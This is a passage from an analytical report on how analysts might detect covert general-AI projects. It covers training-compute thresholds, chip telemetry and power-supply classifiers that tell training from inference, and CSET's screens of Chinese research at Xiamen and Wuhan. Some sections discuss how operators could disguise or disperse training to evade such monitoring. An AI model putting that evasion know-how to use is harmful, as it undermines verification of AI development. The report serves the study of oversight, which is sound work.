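|---|---|---|
| None | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 1.9-fold, from Patel and Han | 9,100 | 13 MW |
| 3-fold, used by Scher and Thiergart | 3,600 | 5 MW |
| 6-fold, from Ho and colleagues | 900 | 1.3 MW |

The slowest rate probably understates progress at leading companies, because Patel and Han tested only public methods, at a small scale, and only in pre-training. The fastest rate may overstate what a hidden team could achieve, since it might not know the companies' best methods. The table covers only the final training run, and a real team would also need computing for experiments and failures. The range matters to an analyst because 13 MW sites are already difficult to search for, and a 1.3 MW site would be the same size as many ordinary clusters at universities and companies. Baker and colleagues limit their verification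 scheme to work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, so a run on 900 chips would fall outside it.

Scher and Thiergart point out that whoever has the most computing power may still build the most capable models as methods become more efficient, because they can use the same methods on more chips. An analyst worried about a rival taking the lead can therefore keep watching the biggest sites, but one worried about a rival reaching a fixed level of capability needs to find smaller sites every year.

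### What Anthropic's figures do to the threshold

In December 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The 32,000 chips in the example would therefore have been enough to train most of them. The disclosure gave outsiders a rare check on their estimates, which had typically been too high. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

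The disclosure also shows how hard it is to infer from a finished model what hardware trained it. Vladimir Nesov had estimated on the forum LessWrong about 3 × 10²⁶ operations for the Opus 4 series of Claude models. He now thinks several of them used less than 10²⁶. Because the models were on sale, he could reason from prices and other public information. An analyst studying a hidden model would have none of that information and could easily conclude that a rival lacked the chips for a model it had already built.

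LessWrong users disagree about what this means for monitoring. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) calls the news very bad for proposed agreements that rely on verifying computing power, since dangerous models might soon come from unmonitored clusters. Nesov replies that a claim about "most" models still allows the most powerful ones to have used more computing power. He guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods could reproduce it with 10²⁶. By his estimates, a threshold of 10²⁶ would just about catch a copy of Fable 5.0 today, but would miss one after the next improvement in training methods.

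Anthropic now recommends a lower threshold for regulating large developers. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss some capable models, and that the company has proposed 10²⁵ since June. Under the assumptions above, a training run of that size needs only 3,200 chips and 4.5 MW. The lower threshold is workable for a regulator, which can ask every company above it what it is doing. An analyst who can't ask would catch more covert projects with the lower threshold, but would also have many more ordinary ones to rule out.

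### Byrnes's case for general AI on very few chips

These calculations assume that a covert project would train models roughly as companies do now. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, expects general AI to come from a different kind of algorithm that would need far less computing power. He argues this in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) and *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023).

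Byrnes points out that people learn to do science and run companies without first reading most of the internet. He thinks much of this ability comes from a fairly simple learning algorithm in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and that researchers could eventually discover it and write it as software. That software would need about as much computing as the brain does. Byrnes thinks one good gaming graphics card could probably run such an AI at human speed, or very roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second.

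Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so an education of that length would take about 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the run in the example. On the same assumptions, 32 chips drawing 45 kW could complete the education in 90 days, if the software could learn that much faster than a person.

Byrnes's conclusion depends heavily on how much computing the brain does, which neuroscience has not settled. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joe Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough, but his central range ran from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Thirty years of learning would take about three chips for 90 days at the bottom of that range, and 10²⁶ operations and the original 32,000 chips at the top.

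Critics also say that a lifetime is the wrong comparison, because evolution spent hundreds of millions of years shaping the brain before any child started learning. Repeating that search would take an enormous amount of computation. Byrnes replies that engineers would design the algorithm instead of evolving it, and that the human genome is too small to contain much of what adults know. This reply is fairly convincing about the computation needed for the final run, but less so about the computation needed to find the algorithm, which might take thousands of failed experiments on far more than 32 chips.

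The biggest weakness of Byrnes's forecast is that nobody has built the kind of system he predicts, whereas methods that use enormous amounts of computing have worked repeatedly. Patel and Han's results don't support it either, since better model designs accounted for only a 3.7-fold gain in six years. But they measured improvements to the current kind of model, and Byrnes is predicting a replacement for it. His forecast deserves some weight, but it would be unwise to plan on it.

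CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a Chinese institute called BIGAI that openly pursues general AI. The institute chose brain-inspired "small data, big task" research over building very large language models, so an analyst who ranked laboratories by their chips would put it well down the list. Yet its head told senior state bodies that the project was as important as China's early nuclear weapons and satellite programmes.

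If Byrnes is right, hardware indicators would barely help distinguish covert projects from ordinary work (their likelihood ratio would be close to one), because thousands of ordinary laboratories own 32 chips. Even an analyst who thinks he is probably wrong has less reason to be reassured by a search that finds nothing. If she thinks there is a one in ten chance that a covert project would use a low-compute method, even a perfect search that found no large hidden site could reduce the odds of a covert project only about tenfold, because one in ten such projects would not need a large site.

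### The military complex near Beijing

In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the US think tank the Atlantic Council, suggests that a military complex under construction southwest of Beijing may be the site of a covert general-AI project. He offers this as a personal opinion, drawing on *Financial Times* reporting that the complex covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground construction.

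Webster argues that the complex's official purpose would explain heavy security and give China a plausible denial. The complex also has room to expand, and a nearby lake could cool the chips and partly mask their heat. He adds that training works better on one large campus than on scattered sites because sending data between sites causes delays.

A command centre would likely have nearly everything on this list too. Grey Dynamics' *China’s Military Ambition Seen in World’s Largest Command Center* reports that military experts expect the complex to replace the Chinese military's existing command centre in the Western Hills. A new wartime headquarters would be large, heavily guarded and partly underground with or without AI chips, so these features have a likelihood ratio near one.

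Webster's size comparison is also misleading. He writes that the complex is far bigger than Hyperion, Meta's planned campus in Louisiana, which he puts at 92 acres. That figure matches the four million square feet of buildings Meta has announced, not the size of the whole site. FAS describes Hyperion as covering an area almost the size of Manhattan.

Webster's point about delays holds for an open project that wants the fastest possible training. A state trying to hide a project might accept the extra cost of spreading it among existing data centres, as Scher and Thiergart expect, instead of building on a site that newspapers already watch. On the other hand, a military headquarters is one of the last places a state would let foreign inspectors enter, which is why Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centres in sensitive military facilities.

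Burying the chips would hide the buildings, but the chips would still give off heat. A site with Horinger's current capacity draws 170 MW for its computers, enough to warm about four tonnes of water by 10°C every second. If the site released that water into the lake, an analyst could use a thermal satellite to look for a persistent warm patch. She could also look for a new substation much larger than a headquarters needs, or a large number of Chinese AI chips not accounted for at any known site.

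Webster reports no public evidence of large AI computing facilities at the complex, although he describes his review as preliminary and non-specialist. He adds that a government committed to such a programme would try to conceal the evidence. The same applies to any other guarded site in China, so it gives no reason to suspect this one. Even if someone found a large computing hall there, the most likely explanation would be ordinary classified military work.

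## What monitoring of computing activity can show

A building's size and electricity use can't show what the chips inside are doing. Measurements from the chips can show more, because training, inference and other computing use power, memory and data connections differently. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used these differences to recognise training with 98.2 per cent accuracy. But recognising training isn't enough to identify a general-AI project, because hospitals and advertising firms train models too.

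### How training differs from other computing

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) divides a training step into three parts. In the forward pass, the model processes data and produces an answer. In the backward pass, the program calculates how each number in the model contributed to the error. The optimiser update then adjusts those numbers. Inference needs only the forward pass.

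Rahman and Tajdari point out that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as much as reading it. The optimiser update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip's power draw briefly dips. Training also needs more memory than inference with the same model, because the chips have to store the corrections as well as the model.

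When many chips train a model together, they all compute for a while and then exchange their corrections to the model. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) puts this cycle at about once a second, with power falling by roughly 30 per cent during each exchange. Chips running inference are less likely to work in step, because users send their requests at different times. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training left about 3 per cent of the power capacity spare, because the chips peaked together, while inference left about 21 per cent.

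Training and inference also differ in their data traffic. Chips that train a model together must exchange updates to the whole model, whereas separate groups of chips running inference need to exchange little more than text.

### The Rahman and Tajdari experiment

Every second, Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already report: how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received. None of these reveals the model, its training data or its code.

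The experiment consisted of 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to Nvidia's B200 data-centre chip. There were 867 training runs and 352 inference runs. The other 185 included cryptocurrency mining, scientific simulation, video rendering and idle chips.

Rahman and Tajdari divided the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as the average power draw and how regularly it rose and fell. They then classified the windows using a random forest, a collection of 400 decision trees that each apply a series of yes-or-no tests to a window and vote on its class. They tested the forest only on runs they had not used to build it.

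The classifier recognised 98.9 per cent of training windows (its recall) and wrongly labelled 3.06 per cent of other windows as training (its false-positive rate). Accuracy falls when operators disguise their work, reaching 43 per cent in the hardest cases.

At this error rate, a monitor that gave one verdict on each of 10,000 jobs, none of them training, would raise about 306 false alarms. But a job that runs for a whole day fills 2,880 windows, so a monitor that raised an alarm at the first suspicious window would probably raise many more. One that waited for a consistent pattern could raise far fewer.

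Some ordinary work is particularly easy to mistake for training. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 set-ups on an H100 chip, none of which involved training, and compared how much arithmetic each did per byte fetched from memory. By that measure, 101 of them looked like training, which is why the classifier also needs to track changes over time. Language models reading prompts came especially close. In Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), one of two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp labelled all of the prompt-reading work as training. A law firm using AI to read thousands of contracts might therefore look like an AI developer.

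The results also depend on which chips the researchers use to build the classifier. Versions built with readings from a single consumer card often scored below 50 per cent on data-centre chips, but those built on one data-centre chip and tested on another consistently scored above 90 per cent. When Rahman and Tajdari used eight GPU models to build the classifier, it was more than 99 per cent accurate on the ninth. A regulator could therefore collect readings from many kinds of chip in advance. But all nine models came from Nvidia, so the classifier might do badly at a Chinese site that uses Huawei chips.

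Rahman and Tajdari used no more than eight chips in any run, and the largest model they trained had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They expect larger runs to remain distinctive because the chips have to communicate so much. That seems likely, but they haven't tested it.

### Measuring the power supply

The weakness of the built-in readings is that the owner of the chips controls the software that reports them. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this by clamping a sensor around the power cable of a single H200 chip. Their classifier used five-second recordings to tell training, inference and other computing apart with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models they had not used to build it.

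A meter on the power supply of a whole data centre would be easier to install than a sensor on every chip. Kimpson and colleagues tested this idea on simulated data, looking for the once-a-second rhythm of large training runs. Their method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs within five minutes. It raised a false alarm in 1 per cent of five-minute periods without a large run, which would be about three a day at a site with no such runs. When Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from successive periods, only 3 of 2,000 simulated sites without large runs triggered an alarm over a day.

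Detection may be harder at real sites than in simulations, because the same innocent activity could produce the rhythm day after day. Servers reading prompts under steady demand might produce it, as might a company testing a finished model on a large batch of questions. Small training runs have the rhythm too, and the meter can't be used to tell which run produced it or how large that run is.

### Detecting training is not detecting general AI

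All these classifiers were built to detect training, not to tell whether the training is for general AI, which is what the analyst needs to know. If a cloud company used Rahman and Tajdari's classifier on the three customers described earlier, it would probably flag the hospital group, the advertising firm and the secret team at the software consultancy, and it would be correct each time because all three are training models.

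Better accuracy wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 jobs are ordinary training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would correctly flag about 1,978 of them as training, and a perfect classifier would flag all 2,000. The perfect classifier would make no mistakes about the other 8,000 jobs, but it would give the analyst about 22 more innocent training jobs to investigate.

The classifier flags training about 32 times as often as other work (a likelihood ratio of 98.9 divided by 3.06), so a flag is strong evidence that a model is being trained. But there is no evidence that it flags general-AI training more often than an advertising firm's training, so the likelihood ratio among projects that train models is about one.

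The classifier could also miss important parts of a covert project. A team might use much of its computing power to run existing models that write code or propose experiments. The classifier would correctly label this as inference, and the analyst might wrongly dismiss it as unimportant.

### Signs that might narrow the list

More detailed monitoring might help tell training runs apart. Four signs seem worth considering, but there is little evidence for most of them.

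| Sign | Evidence that monitors can detect it | Ordinary work that shows it too |
|---|---|---|
| A run lasting months | Good timing on a single chip | Large commercial language models |
| Thousands of chips working together | Experiments with up to eight chips | Large commercial models |
| A wide mix of tasks | No direct test | General-purpose assistants |
| Automated research agents | No direct test | Coding agents at software companies |

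The length of a training run is the easiest of these to measure. Kimpson monitored one H200 chip for a day and detected all 188 of the training episodes he scored, typically about three seconds after they began. A run of several months would be unusual for a hospital but normal for a company building a large language model.

Even an exact running time isn't enough to work out how much computation took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements on A100 chips in which the energy needed for one operation ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules, depending mainly on the number format. From power readings alone, the researchers couldn't rule out undeclared work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because chips handle some number formats faster than the declared one. If inspectors could re-run the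 declared work under known conditions and impose further restrictions, the figure would fall to about 6 per cent, and they could estimate the size of a run fairly well.

The number of chips working together is probably the most useful of the four signs because, apart from large companies that do so openly, few organisations train one model on thousands of chips. According to Scher and Thiergart, efficient inference needs only dozens to the low hundreds of closely linked chips. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, which relied partly on traffic, recognised at least 99.6 per cent of training that used several chips, but that training never used more than eight. Counting thousands of linked chips would probably require network taps inside the data centre to intercept the data passing between the chips.

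Traffic entering and leaving the site is much less informative. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes it as modest and intermittent, since it consists of things like dataset downloads and software updates, which any business with a data centre needs.

Signs of a wide mix of tasks would be more relevant to the analyst, since generality is part of the definition of general AI. Rahman and Tajdari included training runs for both image classifiers and language models, but gave them all the same label and didn't try to tell them apart. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power and similar measures would reveal a model's training data or design. However, Gargiulo and Kulp cite researchers who recovered the structure of neural networks from a chip's magnetic field, which is some evidence that such measures could reveal the design. Even so, a shopping assistant and an attempt at general AI could have the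 same structure, and both might train on a wide range of data.

Automated research agents, which are programs that plan and run AI experiments with little human help, would presumably produce long periods of inference with many short training runs in between, as they wrote code and tried out ideas. None of the monitoring experiments included such a workload. Vercellino and colleagues note that AI agents make computing use more variable, which could make a typical pattern hard to define.

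### What access the methods need

Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that classifying a state's computing from measures such as power draw would probably be difficult. A government could fool many such methods at a cost it could easily afford. They were more optimistic about first giving inspectors temporary access to the code. The inspectors would record the chips' power draw during approved work and later check that the chips' power draw still matched the recording.

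Kimpson tested this proposal on a single chip, using a monitor built only from recordings of approved work. The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of approved work. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips, each with its own monitor, would produce about 1,100 alarms an hour, although a rate based on one alarm is very uncertain. The recordings also have to be complete. When Kimpson left out recordings of the chip sitting idle, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle.

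An alarm in this system means only that the chip's activity doesn't match what the operator declared. Computing unrelated to AI set off the alarm almost continuously. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to questions and may have an innocent explanation. He also did not test whether the method can tell one kind of training from another. If an operator declared that it was training a shopping assistant, a general-AI run might match the recording well enough to pass.

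A cloud company is in the best position to use the built-in readings, because it controls the machines its customers rent. It could monitor the software consultancy without looking at its files. A state that runs a covert project in its own data centre controls the chips and the readings, so Rahman and Tajdari say that outside monitors would need hardware that protects the readings from tampering. The owner would have to agree to install it. Sensors on power cables need physical access, and a site-wide meter needs the help of the operator or the electricity company.

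These methods therefore work far better for states that have agreed to inspections than for an intelligence service working alone. Baker and colleagues describe six approaches to verification, and national intelligence is the only one they suggest a state might be able to use unilaterally. With enough cooperation, inspectors could also get better evidence of a project's purpose than its power use. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could read the code, or have a data centre trusted by both sides repeat part of a training run to check what data and model design it used.

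## Screening published research for signs of general-AI work

An analyst who can't get inside a data centre can still read what its researchers publish. Papers, conference programmes and university websites show who works on what, and with whom. They may also reveal a project that needs too little computing power to stand out, such as the brain-like AI that Steven Byrnes expects. Members of a covert team would presumably keep their best results secret, but many will have published openly for years before joining.

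The fullest public attempt at such a screen is probably *China's Advanced AI Research* (2022), from CSET, the Georgetown research centre. Hannas, Chang and colleagues used open sources to try to identify who in China was taking what steps towards general AI. They relied mainly on public statements, so they mapped open work more than they searched for hidden work. Like the surveys of declared projects, such a map can help an analyst rule out open work, but it can also show when researchers move or change subject.

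### From a list of institutions to an alert

Hannas and colleagues use the term "general AI" instead of "AGI" because people usually take "AGI" to mean human-level intelligence, and then argue about consciousness, emotion and other traits that a powerful machine might not need. "General AI" doesn't imply a human standard, and it follows the word order of the usual Chinese term.

This choice lets them consider very different kinds of research, but it also makes their standard less strict. They use "general AI" as a synonym for "advanced AI", and their example of the trend is GPT-3, a language model that companies were already using for customer service. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* that the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", depending on the context. A search for it will therefore find both a laboratory trying to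 build general AI and a company selling a chatbot with many uses.

The 2022 method has six steps:

1. **Seed list.** The researchers chose ten institutions for each of three routes to general AI: mainstream machine learning, brain-inspired AI, and devices that connect brains to computers (together with brain-like chips). They judged institutions by their standing, publications and stated aims.
2. **Database.** They added Chinese speakers at general-AI conferences since 2009, scientists at brain-inspired AI institutes, and authors found through searches of Chinese journals. The database links people to organisations and shows who writes with whom.
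3. **Indicators.** They drew up one list of general signs, such as new buildings and bigger budgets, and another of research topics that deserve attention.
4. **Keywords.** They turned these into search terms in English and Chinese, and planned to keep the list between 100 and 200 terms.
5. **Alerts.** Programs regularly search the database, a large collection of scholarly papers, and the internet for the keywords.
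6. **Human review.** Analysts discard irrelevant results and decide what the rest mean.

Indicators exist for weapons of mass destruction, but Hannas and colleagues found no existing set for general AI, because specialists do not agree on the goal and nobody has reached it. They wrote their own lists based on their reading and called the result a first attempt. The lists are informed guesses about what general-AI work looks like, and nobody had checked them against examples.

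The human part of the work is expensive. Hannas and colleagues proposed a permanent staff of about eleven, more than half of them Chinese linguists. Even identifying authors is difficult, because many Chinese names look the same in Roman letters. In a 2023 follow-up, CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*, much the same team could not match 30 per cent of first authors on English-language papers to their names in Chinese characters, so a scientist who switched to English-language journals might seem to have stopped publishing.

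### How often ordinary work shows the same signs

Nobody has counted how often ordinary work shows the signs on the CSET lists, so the grades below are rough judgements.

| Indicator or keyword | Ordinary work that shows it | How common it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Active learning | A hospital's model picks the scans that doctors should label next | Very common |
| Anomaly detection | Banks look for fraud | Very common |
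| Adversarial networks | Engineers generate realistic images | Very common |
| Transfer learning | A company adapts a model to a new job | Very common |
| Increased budgets | Any AI company that is growing | Very common |
| Continual learning | Engineers teach a model new skills without starting again | Common |
| "Artificial general intelligence" | Company announcements and government plans | Once rare, now common |
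| Recursive self-improvement | Companies use AI to help build their next model | Once rare, now fairly common |
| Spiking neural networks | Engineers design low-power chips | Uncommon |
| Concentrations of known researchers | A new institute recruits a team | Uncommon |
| "Disappearance" of researchers or lines of research | People retire or join companies, and ideas fail | Uncommon |
| Whole-brain emulation | Neuroscientists and philosophers discuss it | Rare |

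The most common keywords would flag a hospital or a bank as readily as a general-AI project. It is more useful to look for established research groups that suddenly stop publishing, because this doesn't happen often, though it can have many causes besides secrecy. A sign that is rare in ordinary work can still be useless. Few ordinary projects mention whole-brain emulation, but a covert team training a large language model would have no reason to mention it either.

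Some indicators may be evidence against a covert project. The lists include AI safety research, and Hannas and colleagues suggest in a note that China joins international safety projects to build trust and encourage monitors to look elsewhere. This is possible, but publishing safety work gives outsiders more to examine, which a covert laboratory would probably want to avoid. If covert projects publish less safety research than ordinary ones, the likelihood ratio is below one, and a safety paper is weak evidence that a project is not covert.

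The keyword list also appears to contain mistakes. It translates "architecture search", a way of designing neural networks automatically, with the Chinese word for buildings, and "intelligence explosion" as "knowledge explosion". It also includes "relative strength index (RSI)", which traders use to judge share prices, probably because AI researchers use the same abbreviation for recursive self-improvement. A program using these terms would send its analysts papers about buildings and shares. For the 2023 study, the researchers tested their translations first.

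Like declared aims, the keyword "artificial general intelligence" has become less useful for screening research. China's March 2026 Five-Year Plan, quoted in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, calls for exploring paths to general AI. Chinese professors applying for state funding now have a good reason to use the phrase, whatever their projects are about.

Counting how often the phrase "general AI" appears won't settle how serious China is about it. Even experts who read the same public record disagree. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a US think tank, argues that anyone who thinks the Communist Party is indifferent to general AI misunderstands China's system, in which the state builds computing centres and funds research while companies apply the results. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by ChinaTalk, said in December 2025 that China did not strike him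 as "that AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that general AI matters above all.

### Xiamen: a search that could not clear its target

Hugo de Garis, a researcher who wanted to build an artificial brain, ran a project at Xiamen University from 2008 until about 2011. Baum's 2017 survey treated it as finished. Hannas and colleagues looked again in 2021 and found several things that they took as signs of a revival:

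- The university had a new AI institute with an unusually high number of tenure-track posts.
- The institute worked on machine vision and pattern recognition, and cooperated with Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei.
- One of its professors had called "catastrophic forgetting", a model's tendency to lose old skills while learning new ones, the key problem for general AI.
- Ben Goertzel, a well-known advocate of general AI, was a visiting professor.
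- Researchers at the university had written 93 papers with Tencent and 46 with Huawei.

They found no active general-AI programme, but called this "likely a distinction without a difference" because they saw ample evidence that the university was moving back towards such research, "if it ever left it".

It is hard to think of a finding that would have cleared the university under this reasoning. Papers about general AI kept appearing after de Garis's project ended, which suggested continuing interest. If they had stopped, an analyst could have pointed to the "disappearance" of a line of research, which is also on the list. The new institute suggested a revival, but without it the researchers could still have pointed to old team members still on the staff. The researchers wrote that they doubted de Garis had left no legacy.

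Probability theory doesn't allow evidence to work like this. If finding a programme would have made the suspicion stronger, then a competent search that finds none must make it weaker, at least slightly. An analyst can protect herself from the mistake by writing down beforehand what would count in the university's favour. For Xiamen, she might have chosen these findings:

- No group at the university has staff or money specifically for general AI.
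- The share of its AI papers that mention general AI is no higher than at similar universities.
- Its joint papers with Tencent are mostly about Tencent's ordinary products.
- The former members of de Garis's team now work mostly on other subjects.

If she found all four, she should treat Xiamen like any other university with an AI institute. Hannas and colleagues could not have applied the second test, because they compared Xiamen's output from year to year but not with that of other universities. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether 93 joint papers with Tencent is a lot.

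They did not accuse Xiamen University of hiding anything, though. It may well have been moving towards general AI in their broad sense of the term, as were many other universities. The 2023 study provides weak evidence in Xiamen's favour, because the university was not among the twelve Chinese institutions with the most papers and so contributed at most 35 of the 850 collected.

### Wuhan: a centre that the newspapers had announced

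Hannas and colleagues describe Xiamen as a success for their method and Wuhan as a failure, which is odd because they found no programme in Xiamen, while there was relevant activity to find in Wuhan. In May 2021, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation (CASIA), Huawei and a local development zone announced plans for a "Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform", and the city's AI computing centre opened the same month. Hannas and colleagues missed these events at the time and only later recognised Wuhan as a growing centre.

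Looking back, the researchers found clues they had overlooked. The most striking was about money. In 2020 they had compiled research grants for AI and brain science from China's main science foundation. The 118 grants from 2018 and 2019 averaged about $116,000. They had left out two others as outliers: $10.2 million for a system to map whole brains, and $2.8 million for imaging the connections in brains. Both went to professors at the same university in Wuhan, and together they were worth nearly as much as the other 118 combined.

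They now regard this as a mistake. An analyst should have asked about grants of that size, but the grants may have had little to do with general AI. Both paid for brain imaging, which needs costly equipment, while a typical AI project needs mostly salaries and computing time. The centre that emerged in 2021 depended on Huawei's computers and CASIA's large model, not on brain maps.

Wuhan University's publication ranking is an even weaker clue. Its School of Information Management had the second-highest number of AI papers in Chinese journals in 2020, which surprised Hannas and colleagues. But the school had ranked first in 2015, so its position was not evidence of a new centre. The same table shows that four other institutions, only one of them in Wuhan, had risen more than 20 places in five years. An analyst who followed up every outlier would have had to investigate them all.

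The most useful clue was the announcement, which contained the words "general artificial intelligence" and the name of the city. A reliable news alert would have caught it. The screen missed a project that its backers were advertising, and one they wanted to hide would have been much harder to find.

Later evidence confirms that Wuhan matters. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes two new research institutes in the city, one led by CASIA and the other by Peking University. The Peking University group is building a "social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people that would help officials predict the effects of their decisions. Its developers also hope that AI will become more general by learning from such an environment. Even if it doesn't, officials would have ordinary uses for the simulator, including surveillance.

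The AI computing centre had a capacity of 400 petaflops, or 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, in September 2024. Even at full speed, it would need almost eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations. All the city's computing centres together, with a projected 30 exaflops in 2025, could do it in about 39 days. The largest of these projects would therefore need either much of the city's capacity or a method that uses far less computing.

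Nearly all the evidence in the 2025 report comes from official websites and newspapers. Counting papers would have been little help, since no Wuhan institution is among the top twelve in the 2023 study. CSET suggests that Beijing does the research while Wuhan tests and uses the results. This is plausible, and it means that screening publications may miss a city where people run a system if the papers about it are written elsewhere.

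### Alternatives to large language models

Hannas and colleagues have argued since 2022 that China is following several routes to general AI at once. For their January 2025 report on criticism of large language models, they searched for Chinese papers that mentioned both general AI and these models. They found 78 papers, rejected 15 as off topic and chose 24 of the remaining 63 as good examples of research on the models' weaknesses.

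The 24 papers show that a paper's topic reveals little about a project's purpose. They include a survey of why chatbots make false statements and a study of cheaper ways to fine-tune a model, both problems that any company selling a chatbot wants solved. Other papers are more ambitious, such as one by Zhu Songchun, the head of BIGAI, on what large language models lack as a route to general AI. Zhu has compared the progress of Chinese models to climbing Mount Everest when the real goal is the moon. Large models have become much better at reasoning since then, which weakens the case that general AI needs a different approach. Chinese institutions are still exploring the alternatives.

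One of these is embodied AI, which learns by acting through a robot or in a simulated world. In *China's Embodied AI*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) counted Chinese papers on the subject up to September 2025 and found a rapid increase. Tsinghua University had the most, with 43, and again no Wuhan institution was in the top twelve. China Unicom, a state telephone company, was the only company in the top 25, which they called an anomaly. They found an ordinary explanation in the company's public statements. It was upgrading its mobile network to support embodied AI.

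That is a better way to treat an anomaly than the reasoning about Xiamen. The researchers also acknowledge that it is hard to tell how much of this work will bring general AI closer and how much will only produce better robots. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, emphasises the second possibility. In an April 2026 analysis, it links China's interest in embodied AI to labour shortages, rising wages and industrial policy, and lists general AI only as a possible benefit. A robotics company trying to replace factory workers would publish many of the same papers as a team that saw robots as a route to general AI.

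### What brain-inspired research would look like in print

Some brain-inspired projects need very little power. In 2020, researchers at Zhejiang University and Zhejiang Lab presented a computer with 792 brain-like chips that could imitate about 120 million neurons, roughly as many as a mouse has. According to Hannas and colleagues, it used 350 to 500 watts, about as much as a gaming computer. No satellite could have detected it, but the researchers announced it publicly.

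A reader can learn little from the label "brain-inspired" alone. Hannas and colleagues distinguish three uses of it. Some researchers run accurate mathematical descriptions of real brain processes on a computer. Others write ordinary learning algorithms and point out similarities to the brain. Still others call any attempt at machine intelligence brain-inspired because intelligence first appeared in brains. Only the first use clearly separates brain-inspired research from standard machine learning.

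An analyst could look for more specific terms. "Spiking neural networks" are made of artificial neurons that exchange brief pulses, as real neurons do. "Spike-timing-dependent plasticity" is a rule that strengthens or weakens connections depending on when those pulses arrive. "Connectomics" is the mapping of a brain's connections. These terms would separate brain-inspired work from most commercial AI, but not from medical research or the design of efficient chips.

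Ordinary neuroscience causes many of the false alarms. For the 2023 study, CSET excluded papers in which AI had only a supporting role. This removed two of the ten institutions that the 2022 report had listed as pursuing general AI through brain-inspired research. Research on connecting brains to computers, another of the three routes in the 2022 report, had an even lower yield. The researchers found 4,078 Chinese papers on it, but only a few specifically concerned general AI.

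A change in what a team publishes might be more informative than the terms it uses. A group that has spent years measuring memory in mice might start publishing learning algorithms, take on chip designers as co-authors, and test one system on memory, planning and language together. Such breadth seems unusual. The 2023 study sorted its 850 papers into a dozen topics, including memory, perception and reasoning, and only 105 of them fitted more than one. But a team designing a household robot would also need to combine several of these abilities, so an analyst would still need to find out what the system was for.

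### Scoring a screen against known cases

The 2023 study offers a rough check on the earlier list of institutions. The researchers discarded thousands of routine papers on subjects such as self-driving cars and kept 850, from 2018 to 2022, on subjects they considered steps towards general AI. Of the 20 institutions on the 2022 lists for mainstream and brain-inspired AI, 17 had papers in the new collection. These 17 averaged 25.2 papers each, compared with 3.9 for all 370 Chinese institutions in the collection. CSET takes this as confirmation that the original choices were sound.

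The result is encouraging, but the check was not independent. The researchers searched partly for papers by leading scientists they had identified in earlier work, so they were more likely to find institutions they already knew. They also did not adjust their paper counts for the size of each institution. Peking University had 153 papers and BIGAI had 39, but BIGAI is a much smaller and newer institute, so general AI may well make up a larger share of its work. The collection also included papers from another 353 institutions that were not on the 2022 lists, and nobody knows how many of those institutions were false alarms. CSET acknowledges that its selection of papers relied on expert opinion that outsiders cannot reproduce.

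A fairer test would use a cut-off date. The testers would choose laboratories now known to be pursuing general AI, and a larger group of ordinary laboratories of similar size. Two teams of reviewers would separately grade documents from before that date, with the names removed. If the reviewers flagged 16 of 20 general-AI laboratories and 40 of 200 ordinary ones, the screen's likelihood ratio would be 80 per cent divided by 20 per cent, or four. If the two teams often disagreed, the score would depend too much on who did the reviewing.

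Zhipu would be a good test case. The 2022 seed list did not include the company, but it did include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, where Zhipu's founder Tang Jie had a leading role. DeepSeek would be another, with a later cut-off date because it was founded in 2023. Hannas and colleagues cite its sudden rise as evidence that the United States has no reliable system for tracking Chinese AI. The testers should leave out Xiamen and Wuhan because the screen's designers have already studied both.

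Such a test would take much less work now than in 2022, because language models can read thousands of papers in full, in both languages, and would probably distinguish neural network architecture from building architecture. But all the known cases are projects that announced themselves, so even an excellent score would not show how well the screen works when a team chooses its publications to mislead.

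## Secrecy, hiring and funding as evidence of intent

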